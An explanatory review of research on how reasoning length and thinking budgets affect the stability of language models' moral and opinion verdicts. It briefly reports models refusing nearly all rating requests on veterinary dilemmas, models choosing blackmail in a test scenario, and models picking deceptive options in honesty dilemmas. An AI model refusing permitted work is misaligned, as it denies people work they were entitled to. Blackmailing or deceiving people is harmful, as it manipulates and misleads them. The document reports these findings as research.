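# How reasoning length and test-time compute affect the stability of language models' moral and opinion verdicts

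## Thinking budgets and two kinds of stability

Large language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. People ask them moral and opinion questions directly. Companies also use them for triage, content moderation and tutoring, which require moral judgment, as Madur notes in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). A model's verdict is the answer it commits to on a moral or opinion question, such as "permissible" or "oppose". Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, and users can ask for more or less reasoning.

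A model's verdicts can be unstable in two ways: the same question can get "permissible" one day and "impermissible" the next, or the answer can change when the question is reworded. Either gives a user reason to doubt the answers. Longer reasoning could reduce one kind of instability while increasing the other. Most of the direct tests of whether it makes verdicts more stable date from 2025 and 2026. They are small, and their results conflict.

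### Between the prompt and the answer

An ordinary language model starts answering straight away, while a reasoning model first generates working called a reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, the model typically uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. It then generates its answer from both the prompt and the trace, so a consideration in the trace can influence the verdict much as a sentence in the prompt could.

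Outsiders often cannot read a model's reasoning trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a second model. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens but charges for them, and says an answer can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. It can go into one longer reasoning trace, or into several answers generated in parallel, from which a program picks the most common or the best. A thinking budget applies to the first use. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) define it as the amount of compute, measured by the length of the reasoning process. They found that using compute for self-consistency, which means generating several traces and taking the most common answer, gave more accurate responses than simply raising the budget.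 They made this comparison on reasoning benchmarks, where a right answer exists.

Users set the thinking budget in one of two ways. The older way is a ceiling in tokens, such as the 10,000 in the example request in Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide. The newer way is an effort level, on a scale that runs from "low" to "max" at Anthropic and starts at "none" for some OpenAI models. Anthropic's newest models don't accept a token ceiling. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", which means the model may skip thinking on a simple request at any level. The number of tokens the model actually produces, called the realised tokens, can therefore be far from the requested budget.

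### Why one prompt can produce two verdicts

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest tokens. At zero, the software always picks the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. At any other setting, two runs of the same prompt can diverge early in the trace, raise different considerations, and reach different verdicts. Users of some leading models cannot turn this randomness off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page requires developers to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit the setting.

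Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on the hardware and on how many users' requests the server processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this batching as a primary reason models look random to users. These tiny differences can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from that point.

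The same team ran two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at the common 16-bit precision, output length varied with a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens for a reasoning model and below 220 for the non-reasoning models. Part of that difference must come from the token limits, since the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

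Binary moral verdicts seem to vary less than this might suggest. Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, running each scenario three times with thinking on and three times with thinking off. For each model and mode, the three identical calls produced differing verdicts on between 0 and 7 scenarios. Three calls can miss some variation, though. A model that returns "yes" 90% of the time will still give three identical verdicts 73% of the time.

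### Measures of stability and drift

Resample stability is agreement between repeated answers to an identical prompt. Let p be the probability that the model says yes. Two independent answers agree if both are yes, which has probability p², or if both are no, which has probability (1 − p)². So

pairwise agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

The share of answer pairs that agree is 1 when the model always gives the same verdict and 0.5 when its verdicts are split evenly. It falls quickly as the verdicts become more mixed. If a model says yes 90% of the time, 82% of pairs agree, and if it says yes 70% of the time, only 58% do.

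Framing stability is agreement between answers to prompts that pose the same decision in different words, order or format. A standard example from psychology describes a health programme as saving 200 of 600 people in one version and as letting 400 of them die in the other. If the model says yes with probability p_A under the first version and p_B under the second, then

framing gap = |p_A − p_B|.

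The flip rate is the share of questions on which the majority verdict changes between two conditions, such as thinking off and thinking on. Madur reports flip rates of 1% to 9% for that comparison, taking the majority of three answers in each mode. With so few answers, chance alone could produce some of the flips, especially on questions where the model is close to evenly split. For example, if a model says yes to a question 70% of the time in both modes, thinking has no effect, but the two majorities will still disagree about 34% of the time.

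Drift is a systematic change in the average verdict as reasoning gets longer. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the probability of yes under short thinking from the probability under long thinking and averages the signed differences over the questions. Verdicts can flip without drift, because ten flips toward yes and ten toward no can cancel out in the average. A model can also drift by several percentage points on every question without flipping any verdict.

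### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers one moral question in two wordings, frame A and frame B. With short thinking, it says yes 70% of the time under frame A and 50% of the time under frame B. With long thinking, it always says yes under frame A and never under frame B.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and half the prompts use each frame, the variance of the answers splits into two parts. The within-frame part is the average of p(1 − p) over the two frames, where p is the probability of a yes, and it measures how much answers vary when the same wording is repeated. The between-frame part is the variance of the two frames' values of p, which equals the framing gap squared, divided by four. For short thinking, the within-frame part is (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.23, and the between-frame part is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01. For long thinking, the within-frame part is 0 and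 the between-frame part is 1² / 4 = 0.25.

| Quantity | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under frame A | 70% | 100% |
| Yes under frame B | 50% | 0% |
| Pairwise agreement within a frame (average) | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Framing gap | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Within-frame variance | 0.23 | 0 |
| Between-frame variance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With long thinking, the wording alone now determines the answer. Someone who reran the prompt a hundred times in a single wording would get a hundred identical answers and might wrongly conclude that the model had settled the question. The overall spread hardly changes, so a study that pooled the two frames and reported only that figure would also miss the effect. If long thinking had instead brought both frames to 50%, the framing gap would have vanished, but repeated answers would have become as inconsistent as possible.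 An experiment has to both repeat each prompt and vary its wording to distinguish these cases.

### What longer thinking might be expected to do

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, intuitive judgment, often called System 1, from slow, deliberate thought, or System 2, which can catch and override System 1's errors. AI researchers have borrowed the terms. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies models that answer directly as System 1 and models that generate explicit steps as System 2. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, draws a prediction from the analogy. If a reasoning trace does what deliberation does in people, longer traces should make a model less sensitive to features of the prompt that ought not to matter, which would shrink the framing gap.

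Kraishan tested this with seven models and 12,350 calls, using 30 vignettes about managerial decisions that covered six known biases, including framing. The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as the number of tokens actually used grew. This is evidence against the expectation, but it is weak evidence where moral questions are concerned, because the vignettes were about management, there were only five for each bias, and the traces were fairly short, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens for any vignette and setting.

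The rival expectation is that a longer chain gives irrelevant details and random turns more chances to affect the verdict. Ji and colleagues note that errors in intermediate steps can accumulate until the final answer is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues describe rounding differences in early tokens that "cascade into divergent chains of thought". To illustrate with an invented rate, if each step had a 1% chance of a turn that decides the verdict, a ten-step trace would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such turn, and a hundred-step trace about 63%. On some tasks with known answers, accuracy also falls as traces lengthen, a pattern called inverse scaling in test-time compute.

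The arithmetic assumes that no turn is undone, but reasoning traces do contain checking and backtracking. The effect of longer thinking therefore depends largely on whether the model corrects mistakes faster than it makes new ones. In mathematics a wrong step is often detectable, because a sum doesn't come out or a test case fails. There are fewer such signals when a moral argument has started from a loaded word, so success at mathematics is weak evidence that longer thinking will make moral verdicts more stable.

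The second expectation also combines two mechanisms with different effects. Random turns in the reasoning lower resample stability. As in the invented model above, an irrelevant detail that every trace picks up and builds on widens the framing gap, and it may even raise resample stability because all the traces then reason in the same direction.

Human evidence supports the dual-process view less than the analogy suggests, at least for moral dilemmas. The theory holds that reflection produces utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall outcome, and that emotion produces deontological ones, which follow moral norms such as the one against killing. Patil et al. (2021) call the evidence for the role of reasoning "far less consistent" than the evidence for the role of emotion. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023)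 ran three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about reasons before judging and others judged intuitively. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms (a modest pooled effect, d = 0.31), regardless of how long they took, and had no reproducible effect on their sensitivity to consequences. A further group in the third experiment, who paused to think about their intuitions, showed no such shift. The content of people's thoughts seems to have mattered more than the time they spent thinking. These results concern the direction in which judgments move, the counterpart of drift. Nobody judged the same dilemma twice, so the experiments don't show whether reflection makes a person's verdicts more repeatable.

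### Stability without an answer key

Moral and opinion questions usually lack the correct answers that mathematics benchmarks have. Madur, for example, uses no external "correct" label and relies entirely on agreement, within a model and between models. Agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy because a model can be stable for bad reasons. A model that answered "permissible" to everything would get perfect scores for resample stability and framing stability, and one that always picked the first option would look perfectly stable unless the test reversed the order of the options.

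Instability is easier to interpret, at least across frames. If two prompts pose the same decision and the model's verdict is yes for one and no for the other, one of those verdicts must be mistaken, even if we don't know which. This inference depends on the prompts being equivalent. Rewording a dilemma can introduce a morally relevant difference, such as whether a victim consented, and a different verdict may then be correct.

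Disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt is harder to interpret. A 60–40 split may come from arbitrary steps in the reasoning traces, or it may accurately reflect a question with good arguments on both sides. In the second case, longer thinking that moved the split to 100–0 would make the model's answers more stable but hide how close the question was.

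## How reasoning length is varied and how much thinking takes place

Testing whether longer reasoning makes a verdict more stable requires lengthening the reasoning trace without changing anything else. No available method quite does this. Some also change the prompt or the model's behaviour, and others barely change the length.

### Ways of changing the length

The simplest method is to switch thinking on and off. Madur did this with five models, keeping each model's weights the same in both modes, so any difference in verdicts beyond chance comes from the switch. With only two settings, the comparison can't show whether an effect grows with reasoning length. Some models also don't allow thinking to be turned off completely. The lowest setting on Gemini 3 Flash, "minimal", still allows a little thinking. Kraishan could not turn thinking off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3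 and used sibling models without a thinking mode as the baseline, so for those two families the comparison changes the weights as well. A model with thinking off can also still reason in its visible answer. Madur's prompt asked for two or three sentences of reasoning in both modes, but it asked for the verdict first, which should keep those sentences from influencing it.

Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect its answers even when it adds almost no thinking. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on twenty moral dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. On two veterinary dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests with thinking off or at low effort, but none of 480 with a thinking ceiling of 8,000 tokens. The typical call under that ceiling contained almost no thinking, so extra deliberation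 is an unlikely explanation. Setting a ceiling also added exactly 29 tokens to the input of otherwise identical requests, apparently on Anthropic's side, which Huang suggests as a possible cause.

Token ceilings and effort levels can each take more than two values. A ceiling matters only if the trace would otherwise exceed it, so raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens does not affect a trace that ends at 600. Effort levels have an order but no unit, so "low" at one company may not match "low" at another. Researchers can hold the prompt fixed and assign either kind of setting at random, which supports a causal claim about the setting. A causal claim about length also requires that the setting changed the length and nothing else that affects the verdict.

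Researchers can also control reasoning length through the prompt, with a word limit or an instruction to think harder. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested several such prompts on a model they had trained to reason with 1,000 worked examples. Their main test was the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the prompt set a token limit, the model stayed within it in two of five runs, because it could not count tokens reliably even after training to do so. A limit on the number of steps worked in three of five runs, but the model compensated by writing a few long steps or many short ones, so it used about the same number of tokens overall. A general instruction to think for a long time did lengthen the reasoning.

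Prompts that tell a model how much to think complicate research on framing stability because they also change the wording of the question. "Think carefully before you judge" may lengthen the reasoning trace, but it may also hint that the obvious answer is wrong.

### Budget forcing and natural variation

Muennighoff and colleagues controlled reasoning length much more tightly with a technique called budget forcing, which intervenes during generation. To shorten a trace, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase once the trace reaches a limit, and optionally adds "Final Answer:". The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has produced. To lengthen a trace, the program replaces the end marker with "Wait" when the model generates it, and lets generation continue. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop, but after "Wait" was added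 it recounted and found three.

Token use stayed within the limit in all five runs. Accuracy on the 30 AIME problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, as the program prolonged the traces. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth time the program suppressed the end of a trace, and too many suppressions could send the model into repetitive loops.

Budget forcing comes closest to a direct intervention on length, since the long and short versions of a trace can be identical up to the point where the program intervenes. It requires access to the trace, which open-weight models allow and most commercial services don't. The word added to extend a trace also carries meaning. When Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the ending twice without adding a word, accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions fell from 57.6% to 55.1%, whereas two rounds of "Wait" raised it to 59.6%. These differences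 amount to only a few questions, but they suggest that the wording of the prompt to continue matters as well as the number of extra tokens. On a moral question, "Wait" straight after a provisional "permissible" reads like an objection, so a changed verdict may be a response to that word. A careful test would try several continuations, including neutral ones, to see whether they all move the verdict the same way. Cutting a trace short has a different weakness, because the verdict then comes from an unfinished argument and may differ from the one the model would give if it reasoned briefly from the start.

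In the remaining method, the researcher asks the model the same question many times without controlling the reasoning length, then compares the short traces with the long ones. This works on any model that reports its token counts, and it holds the question fixed. But the length depends on how the reasoning went, so whatever made a trace long may also have changed its verdict.

Muennighoff and colleagues show most clearly that comparing traces of naturally different lengths can wrongly suggest that longer thinking lowers accuracy. They sampled repeatedly and kept only traces below a chosen limit, from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, whereas it rose when they forced the same model to think longer on the same AIME problems. They attribute the fall to backtracking, since the long traces tended to contain mistakes that the model was trying to correct, while the short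 ones tended to be on the right track from the beginning. In one problem they inspected, the trace sampled under the 4,000-token limit went straight to the correct approach, and the one sampled under the 8,000-token limit backtracked a great deal. The same error is possible with moral questions, because a trace that runs into a conflict between two principles may grow longer and also end in an unusual verdict without the length causing the verdict.

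### Requested budgets and realised tokens

Several studies recorded how many tokens models actually generated, and the counts often bear little relation to what was requested. These include the three studies of judgment by Madur, Kraishan and Huang. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also recorded token counts when a prompt asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under a stated number of tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

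| Study | Model | Requested | Realised tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madur | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ceiling of 1,024 | 33 (mean) |
| Madur | GPT-5.5 | effort "medium" | 84 (mean) |
| Madur | Gemini 3 Flash | level "low" | 532 (mean) |
| Madur | DeepSeek-V3.1 | thinking on | 912 (mean) |
| Madur | Qwen3.5-397B | thinking on | 2,639 (mean) |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ceilings of 1,024 / 4,096 / 8,192 | 437 / 575 / 620 (means) |
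| Kraishan | GPT-5.1 | same three ceilings | 116 / 118 / 118 (means) |
| Kraishan | DeepSeek-R1 | same three ceilings | 1,555 / 1,605 / 1,617 (means) |
| Kraishan | Qwen3, thinking version | same three ceilings | 1,321 / 1,440 / 1,436 (means) |
| Huang | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ceiling of 8,000, effort "low" | 7 (median) |
| Huang | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | effort "max" | 656 (median) |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | prompt asking for 256 / 512 / 1,024 | 433 / 667 / 735 (means) |
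| Verma | Qwen3-30B-A3B | same three requests | 397 / 479 / 565 (means) |

In Madur's "thinking on" condition, the amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, an eightyfold difference. Madur found that thinking changed very few of Claude's verdicts, but that result covers only a sentence or two of thinking per call. Ranking the five models by how much thinking changed their verdicts would partly rank them by how much they thought.

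In Kraishan's study, GPT-5.1 produced 116 to 118 tokens at all three ceilings, so the three conditions were effectively one. The calls went through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers and, according to its documentation, converts a ceiling into an effort level for OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%, but both averaged far below the other two ceilings. Raising the ceiling eightfold increased R1's average token count by about 4%.

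R1 used nearly the same number of thinking tokens on average at every ceiling, so the absence of a trend in its bias is weak evidence about the effect of much longer thinking. Kraishan analysed bias against the tokens actually used, but this can't make up for the missing variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a better contrast, from no thinking to several hundred tokens, although it too used only a small part of the larger ceilings.

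Huang's figure of seven tokens comes from a condition that combined the 8,000-token ceiling with effort set to "low", so it doesn't show what such a ceiling does alone. The effort setting seems to have been decisive, since at low effort without a manual ceiling, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, Claude Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 60.5%. For the two Claude models, low effort was nearly the same as turning thinking off, so agreement between those two conditions would mostly measure how repeatable the model is without thinking.

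Token budgets stated in the prompt controlled reasoning length only loosely. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to use at most 256 tokens, it used 433 on average and exceeded the limit on 82.5% of problems. When allowed 1,024, it used 735 on average. Quadrupling the budget thus increased the length of reasoning by only 70%, and accuracy stayed around 90% throughout. Verma concludes that the problem largely determines the length, and recommends a hard cap for anyone who needs a firm limit.

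A graph of stability against requested budget can therefore be flat either because extra thinking made no difference or because the model did hardly any extra thinking.

### Harder questions produce longer traces

If the problem largely determines reasoning length, then sorting answers by length also sorts them by problem. This creates a confound on moral and opinion questions, because a question with strong considerations on both sides is likely to produce both a long trace and different verdicts on different runs.

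Comparing verdict stability across short and long traces can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers yes to a clear question 95% of the time and to a close question 60% of the time, and thinking has no effect on either figure. The model uses about 300 tokens on the clear question and 1,200 on the close one. Two answers to the clear question will agree 90.5% of the time, and two answers to the close one 52% of the time. If the answers are pooled and split by length, longer traces will have less stable verdicts, even though changing a trace's length would have no effect.

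Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, tested the first half of this confound, the link between difficulty and length, on a task with no correct answer. Participants saw pairs of invented social media posts that imitated hate speech and chose which post was more likely to break a content policy. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs. The choice was easier when one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other. When both contained the same slur, or neither contained any, the choice had to rest on other features, such as the topic, the author's identity or the replies. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs as 1,854 people, who judged 15 pairs each.

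People took 31% longer when the two posts matched in this way. The models' reasoning tokens rose by between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B). The posts all shared a format and differed only in the features that Davidson varied, so longer inputs don't explain the increase. In a sample of 200 reasoning summaries from Gemini, those for matched pairs also mentioned secondary features more often, with 95% mentioning the topic, compared with 78% for the other pairs.

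The evidence for a link with unstable answers is less direct. On the fifth of pairs where a model's traces were longest, it chose the same post as the human participant only 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where they were shortest, it did so 75% to 95% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is 50%. Davidson points out that this doesn't mean longer reasoning led to worse choices, since the task had no right answer and only one person judged each pair. Disagreement with a person also differs from disagreement between two runs of one model. Still, close choices could easily produce both, and the pattern is what one would expect if difficulty lengthened the traces and also made answers diverge.

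Comparing answers to the same question under different thinking settings removes this confound, provided the analysis groups the answers by assigned setting. Medical trials similarly compare patients by assigned treatment, because patients who took every pill may differ from those who didn't. Researchers can also report realised tokens to check that the settings produced different amounts of thinking, but regrouping the answers by realised tokens reintroduces the confound with difficulty. Kraishan fits a separate trend for each vignette, which avoids mixing easy vignettes with hard ones, but the model still has some influence on how many tokens each cell contains.

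### What an experiment has to record and hold fixed

To isolate the effect of thinking, an experiment should use the same prompt and the same weights at every reasoning length, which rules out comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning sibling. Temperature is harder to match. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0 but Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' defaults, partly because Anthropic's thinking mode did not accept 0. This doesn't affect the comparison of each model with thinking on and off, but comparisons between models mix the effects of thinking and temperature. If a model ran at temperature 0 with thinking off and at 1 with thinking on, ordinary sampling noise could be mistaken for an effect of thinking.

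The provider and the software that runs the model can also affect results. Verma cites a survey in which a single distilled reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines (the programs that execute a model), with the same weights, prompts and hardware. The client used to reach the model can also add text. Huang intercepted the traffic of Anthropic's command-line client and found that, by default, it added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each question. Sending requests directly to the provider with recorded settings avoids this.

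The amount of thinking can change even when the model name stays the same. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, at low effort on matched questions, and found that it produced some thinking on 59% of runs in June and none in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model name refers to a fixed snapshot, but the surrounding serving software can change. Huang could not identify what had changed. With thinking off, one measure of sensitivity to option order also roughly halved over the same weeks, so the date of a run can affect verdicts even without a reasoning trace. Huang ran this model at maximum effort about two weeks after the other three settings, so comparisons with the maximum-effort run mix effort with date. Interleaving all the settings over the same days would prevent this.

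Finally, each call needs a record of its reasoning tokens, its answer tokens and the reason it stopped. Many systems apply one output limit to the trace and the answer together, so a long trace can leave no room for a verdict. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens with thinking on, every response hit the limit before the answer began. The scoring program still marked 8.4% of them correct, presumably by picking numbers out of the unfinished traces. On a moral question, a similar program could find "permissible" in the middle of an argument and record a verdict that the model never gave. After a pilot showed the need, Kraishan avoided truncation by giving the answer its own token allowance on top of each thinking limit.

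Discarding unfinished or unreadable answers can bias the results, because those answers are unlikely to be a random sample. Truncation removes the longest traces, which tend to come from the most closely balanced questions, so the remaining answers will look more stable than the full set. Formatting can have a similar effect. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 often put its yes or no in bold with a full stop, and Huang's strict parser failed on 2,400 of 6,912 answers. With thinking off, the same parser had read every answer. It succeeded more often on dilemmas where the model's separate ratings showed a stronger stance. Huang therefore also reported results under a more lenient parser, which recovered all but one of the missing answers.

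## How a verdict forms and changes during thinking

A reasoning trace ends in one verdict, but researchers can also study how the verdict develops before the end. One method is to interrupt the trace, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the better option here is", and read off the probability of each option. This gives a provisional verdict, the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Another method, mid-trace resampling, keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence and has the model continue from that point many times. The share of continuations that end in each verdict estimates how likely the model is to reach that verdict from that point, and the change in that share when a sentence is added measures the sentence's effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace cannot reveal such effects because it is only one of many the model could have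 produced.

Some researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. Probes can succeed early in a trace, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns against treating that success as evidence that the model has already decided. On arithmetic problems, the answer the model gave when asked directly changed substantially during the trace and usually became stably correct only near the end.

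### The first leaning

On some prompts, the verdict hardly depends on the reasoning trace. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt from four open-weight reasoning models, using six sets of prompts with two possible outcomes. One set came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Depending on the model and the set, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes across the ten answers, and the rest produced only one. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, produced both outcomes on most prompts in every set.

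Where all ten answers agreed, Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the model had in effect decided before reasoning. More samples might still have produced a different answer, as with Madur's three, so the true share of undecided prompts is probably higher than the measured one.

The team also resampled traces after every sentence. On undecided prompts, sentences that considered one of the options often shifted the odds, and they report that trivial wording could too. In their example, a request the model might refuse, the model complied 70% of the time when the trace opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". But each figure comes from ten continuations, and a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the openings made no difference.

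A model can keep a strong first leaning even after long thinking. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Under each of five system prompts, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, with thinking on or off. Nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking on, so thinking did help occasionally. The test covers only one factual question and one small model, but it shows how a model can consider distance, weather and effort at length without questioning its first answer.

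### The considerations in the trace

Between its first leaning and its verdict, a model gives reasons in its trace. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tracked which kind of moral reason was most prominent at each step. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four written steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and form a judgment. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two social-contract theories. They call the resulting sequence of frameworks a moral reasoning trajectory.

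The leading framework changed at 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps, depending on the model, and only 16% to 18% of trajectories kept the same leading framework throughout. It is unclear how much of this switching reflects a change of direction in the reasoning. The prompt set a different task at each step, and all three models favoured utilitarian reasons at the third, which called for multiple perspectives. Over a whole trajectory, the points were spread almost evenly across the frameworks, so a small difference could change which one led. A model can also switch frameworks without changing its verdict.

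Switching frameworks did not clearly make the answers less accurate. Trajectories that used one framework matched the benchmarks' labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those that switched at every step, but for Llama the trajectories that switched at every step were more accurate. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, requiring a single framework lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

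Huang, Kwak and An found that persuasion changed a model's judgments more often when they came from unstable trajectories. After the model had given a judgment, they challenged it with an appeal to better outcomes, a supposed expert consensus, or an emotional plea. Judgments from unstable trajectories changed in 88.3% of 60 tests, and judgments from stable ones in 68.3% of 60, a ratio of 1.29 (p = 0.015). Two-thirds of the gap came from the appeal to outcomes, which changed 80% of the unstable group's judgments and 40% of the stable group's. The appeal to experts changed at least 95% in both groups.

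The 60 tests in each group seem to consist of 20 trajectories that each faced all three challenges, so the results are less independent than the significance test requires. The comparison is also observational, so closely balanced dilemmas could cause both the switching and the easily overturned judgments. Every trajectory had four steps, so the experiment cannot show whether longer reasoning would make switching more or less frequent.

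Reasoning traces can also miss relevant considerations. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores traces about moral situations against lists of criteria, found that models varied in how well they identified these considerations. Most models met 72% to 85.5% of the criteria for harmless recommendations, but models averaged only 48% on the criteria for clear, well-supported reasoning. Two runs that include different considerations may reach different verdicts. Longer traces can include more of the relevant considerations, which should make verdicts more consistent across runs, but they can also add irrelevant details. The reasons in a trace may not be the ones that decided the verdict. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether models chose blackmail in a test scenario, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found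 models whose moral justifications did not match their chosen actions.

### Second thoughts

On everyday moral conflicts, re-checking during thinking is associated with less consistent verdicts across prompt formats, although in mathematics it often catches mistakes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave reasoning models 1,200 texts based on r/AmItheAsshole posts, in three prompt formats. A judge model found re-checking in 45.8% of 9,831 traces from Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Re-checking meant that the model tested its conclusion against the facts or considered another interpretation. Scenarios with re-checking under all three formats received the same verdict across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for scenarios with re-checking under none.

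Re-checking probably did not cause most of that difference. When one model re-checked on a scenario, the others did too 85.2% of the time, which suggests that the scenario prompts re-checking. The difficulty of the question is a likely cause of both the re-checking and the difference, as with long traces.

QwQ-32B had the highest flip rate of the four reasoning models tested on the same material, at 22.9% compared with 17.2% to 18.7% for the others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say its traces cycle through alternatives with "but wait" and never anchor the verdict, and they call this reasoning performative. That is an interpretation of one model's style, and the models differ in many other ways that could explain the higher flip rate. Resampling from just before and just after each "but wait" passage would show whether those passages change the verdict.

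### Why reasoning favoured honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tracked models' provisional verdicts as they reasoned about moral dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16, 64 or an unspecified number of sentences.

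When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, and the probability of honesty tended to fall as the price of honesty rose. Reasoning made the honest choice more likely, and longer reasoning generally made it more likely still. Gemini 3 Flash, tested at low, medium and high thinking levels, also became more honest with reasoning, but the level made a negligible difference.

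Reasoning length does not explain all of the effect. The team specified the number of sentences in the prompt, and the instruction to deliberate often shifted the provisional verdict toward honesty before the model had generated any reasoning.

The arguments in the traces do not fully account for the effect either. The team had Gemini 3 Flash read traces from Gemma 27B, cut off before they revealed the decision, and predict the outcome. It was right for about 97% of the traces that led to honesty and about 53% of those that led to deception. The traces did carry information about the outcome, since Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the traces that ended in it and only about 3% of the others, although the team describes the 53% figure as chance level.

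Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states than deceptive ones. Generating text moves the model through these states, so a trace that starts near deception is likely to leave that region, while one that starts near honesty is likely to stay. As evidence, they found that resampling the trace, paraphrasing the dilemma and adding noise to the activations all reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. When they read the provisional verdict after each sentence, stretches of deceptive verdicts were also shorter than stretches of honest ones.

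However, the resampling result follows from the proportions of honest and deceptive answers alone. If a model answers each of many prompts twice, honest-then-deceptive pairs must be as common as deceptive-then-honest pairs, because the order of the two samples is arbitrary. If 80% of answers are honest, equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers switch, but there are only a quarter as many deceptive answers, so they switch four times as often, whatever the geometry.

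Better evidence comes from blending the internal states at the end of two traces that reached the same answer. In Gemma 12B, the blend kept that answer along all 192 paths between honest traces, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Qwen 4B showed no difference until the team added noise, and then only a small one. The geometric account therefore has direct support in Gemma 12B but only weak support in Qwen 4B.

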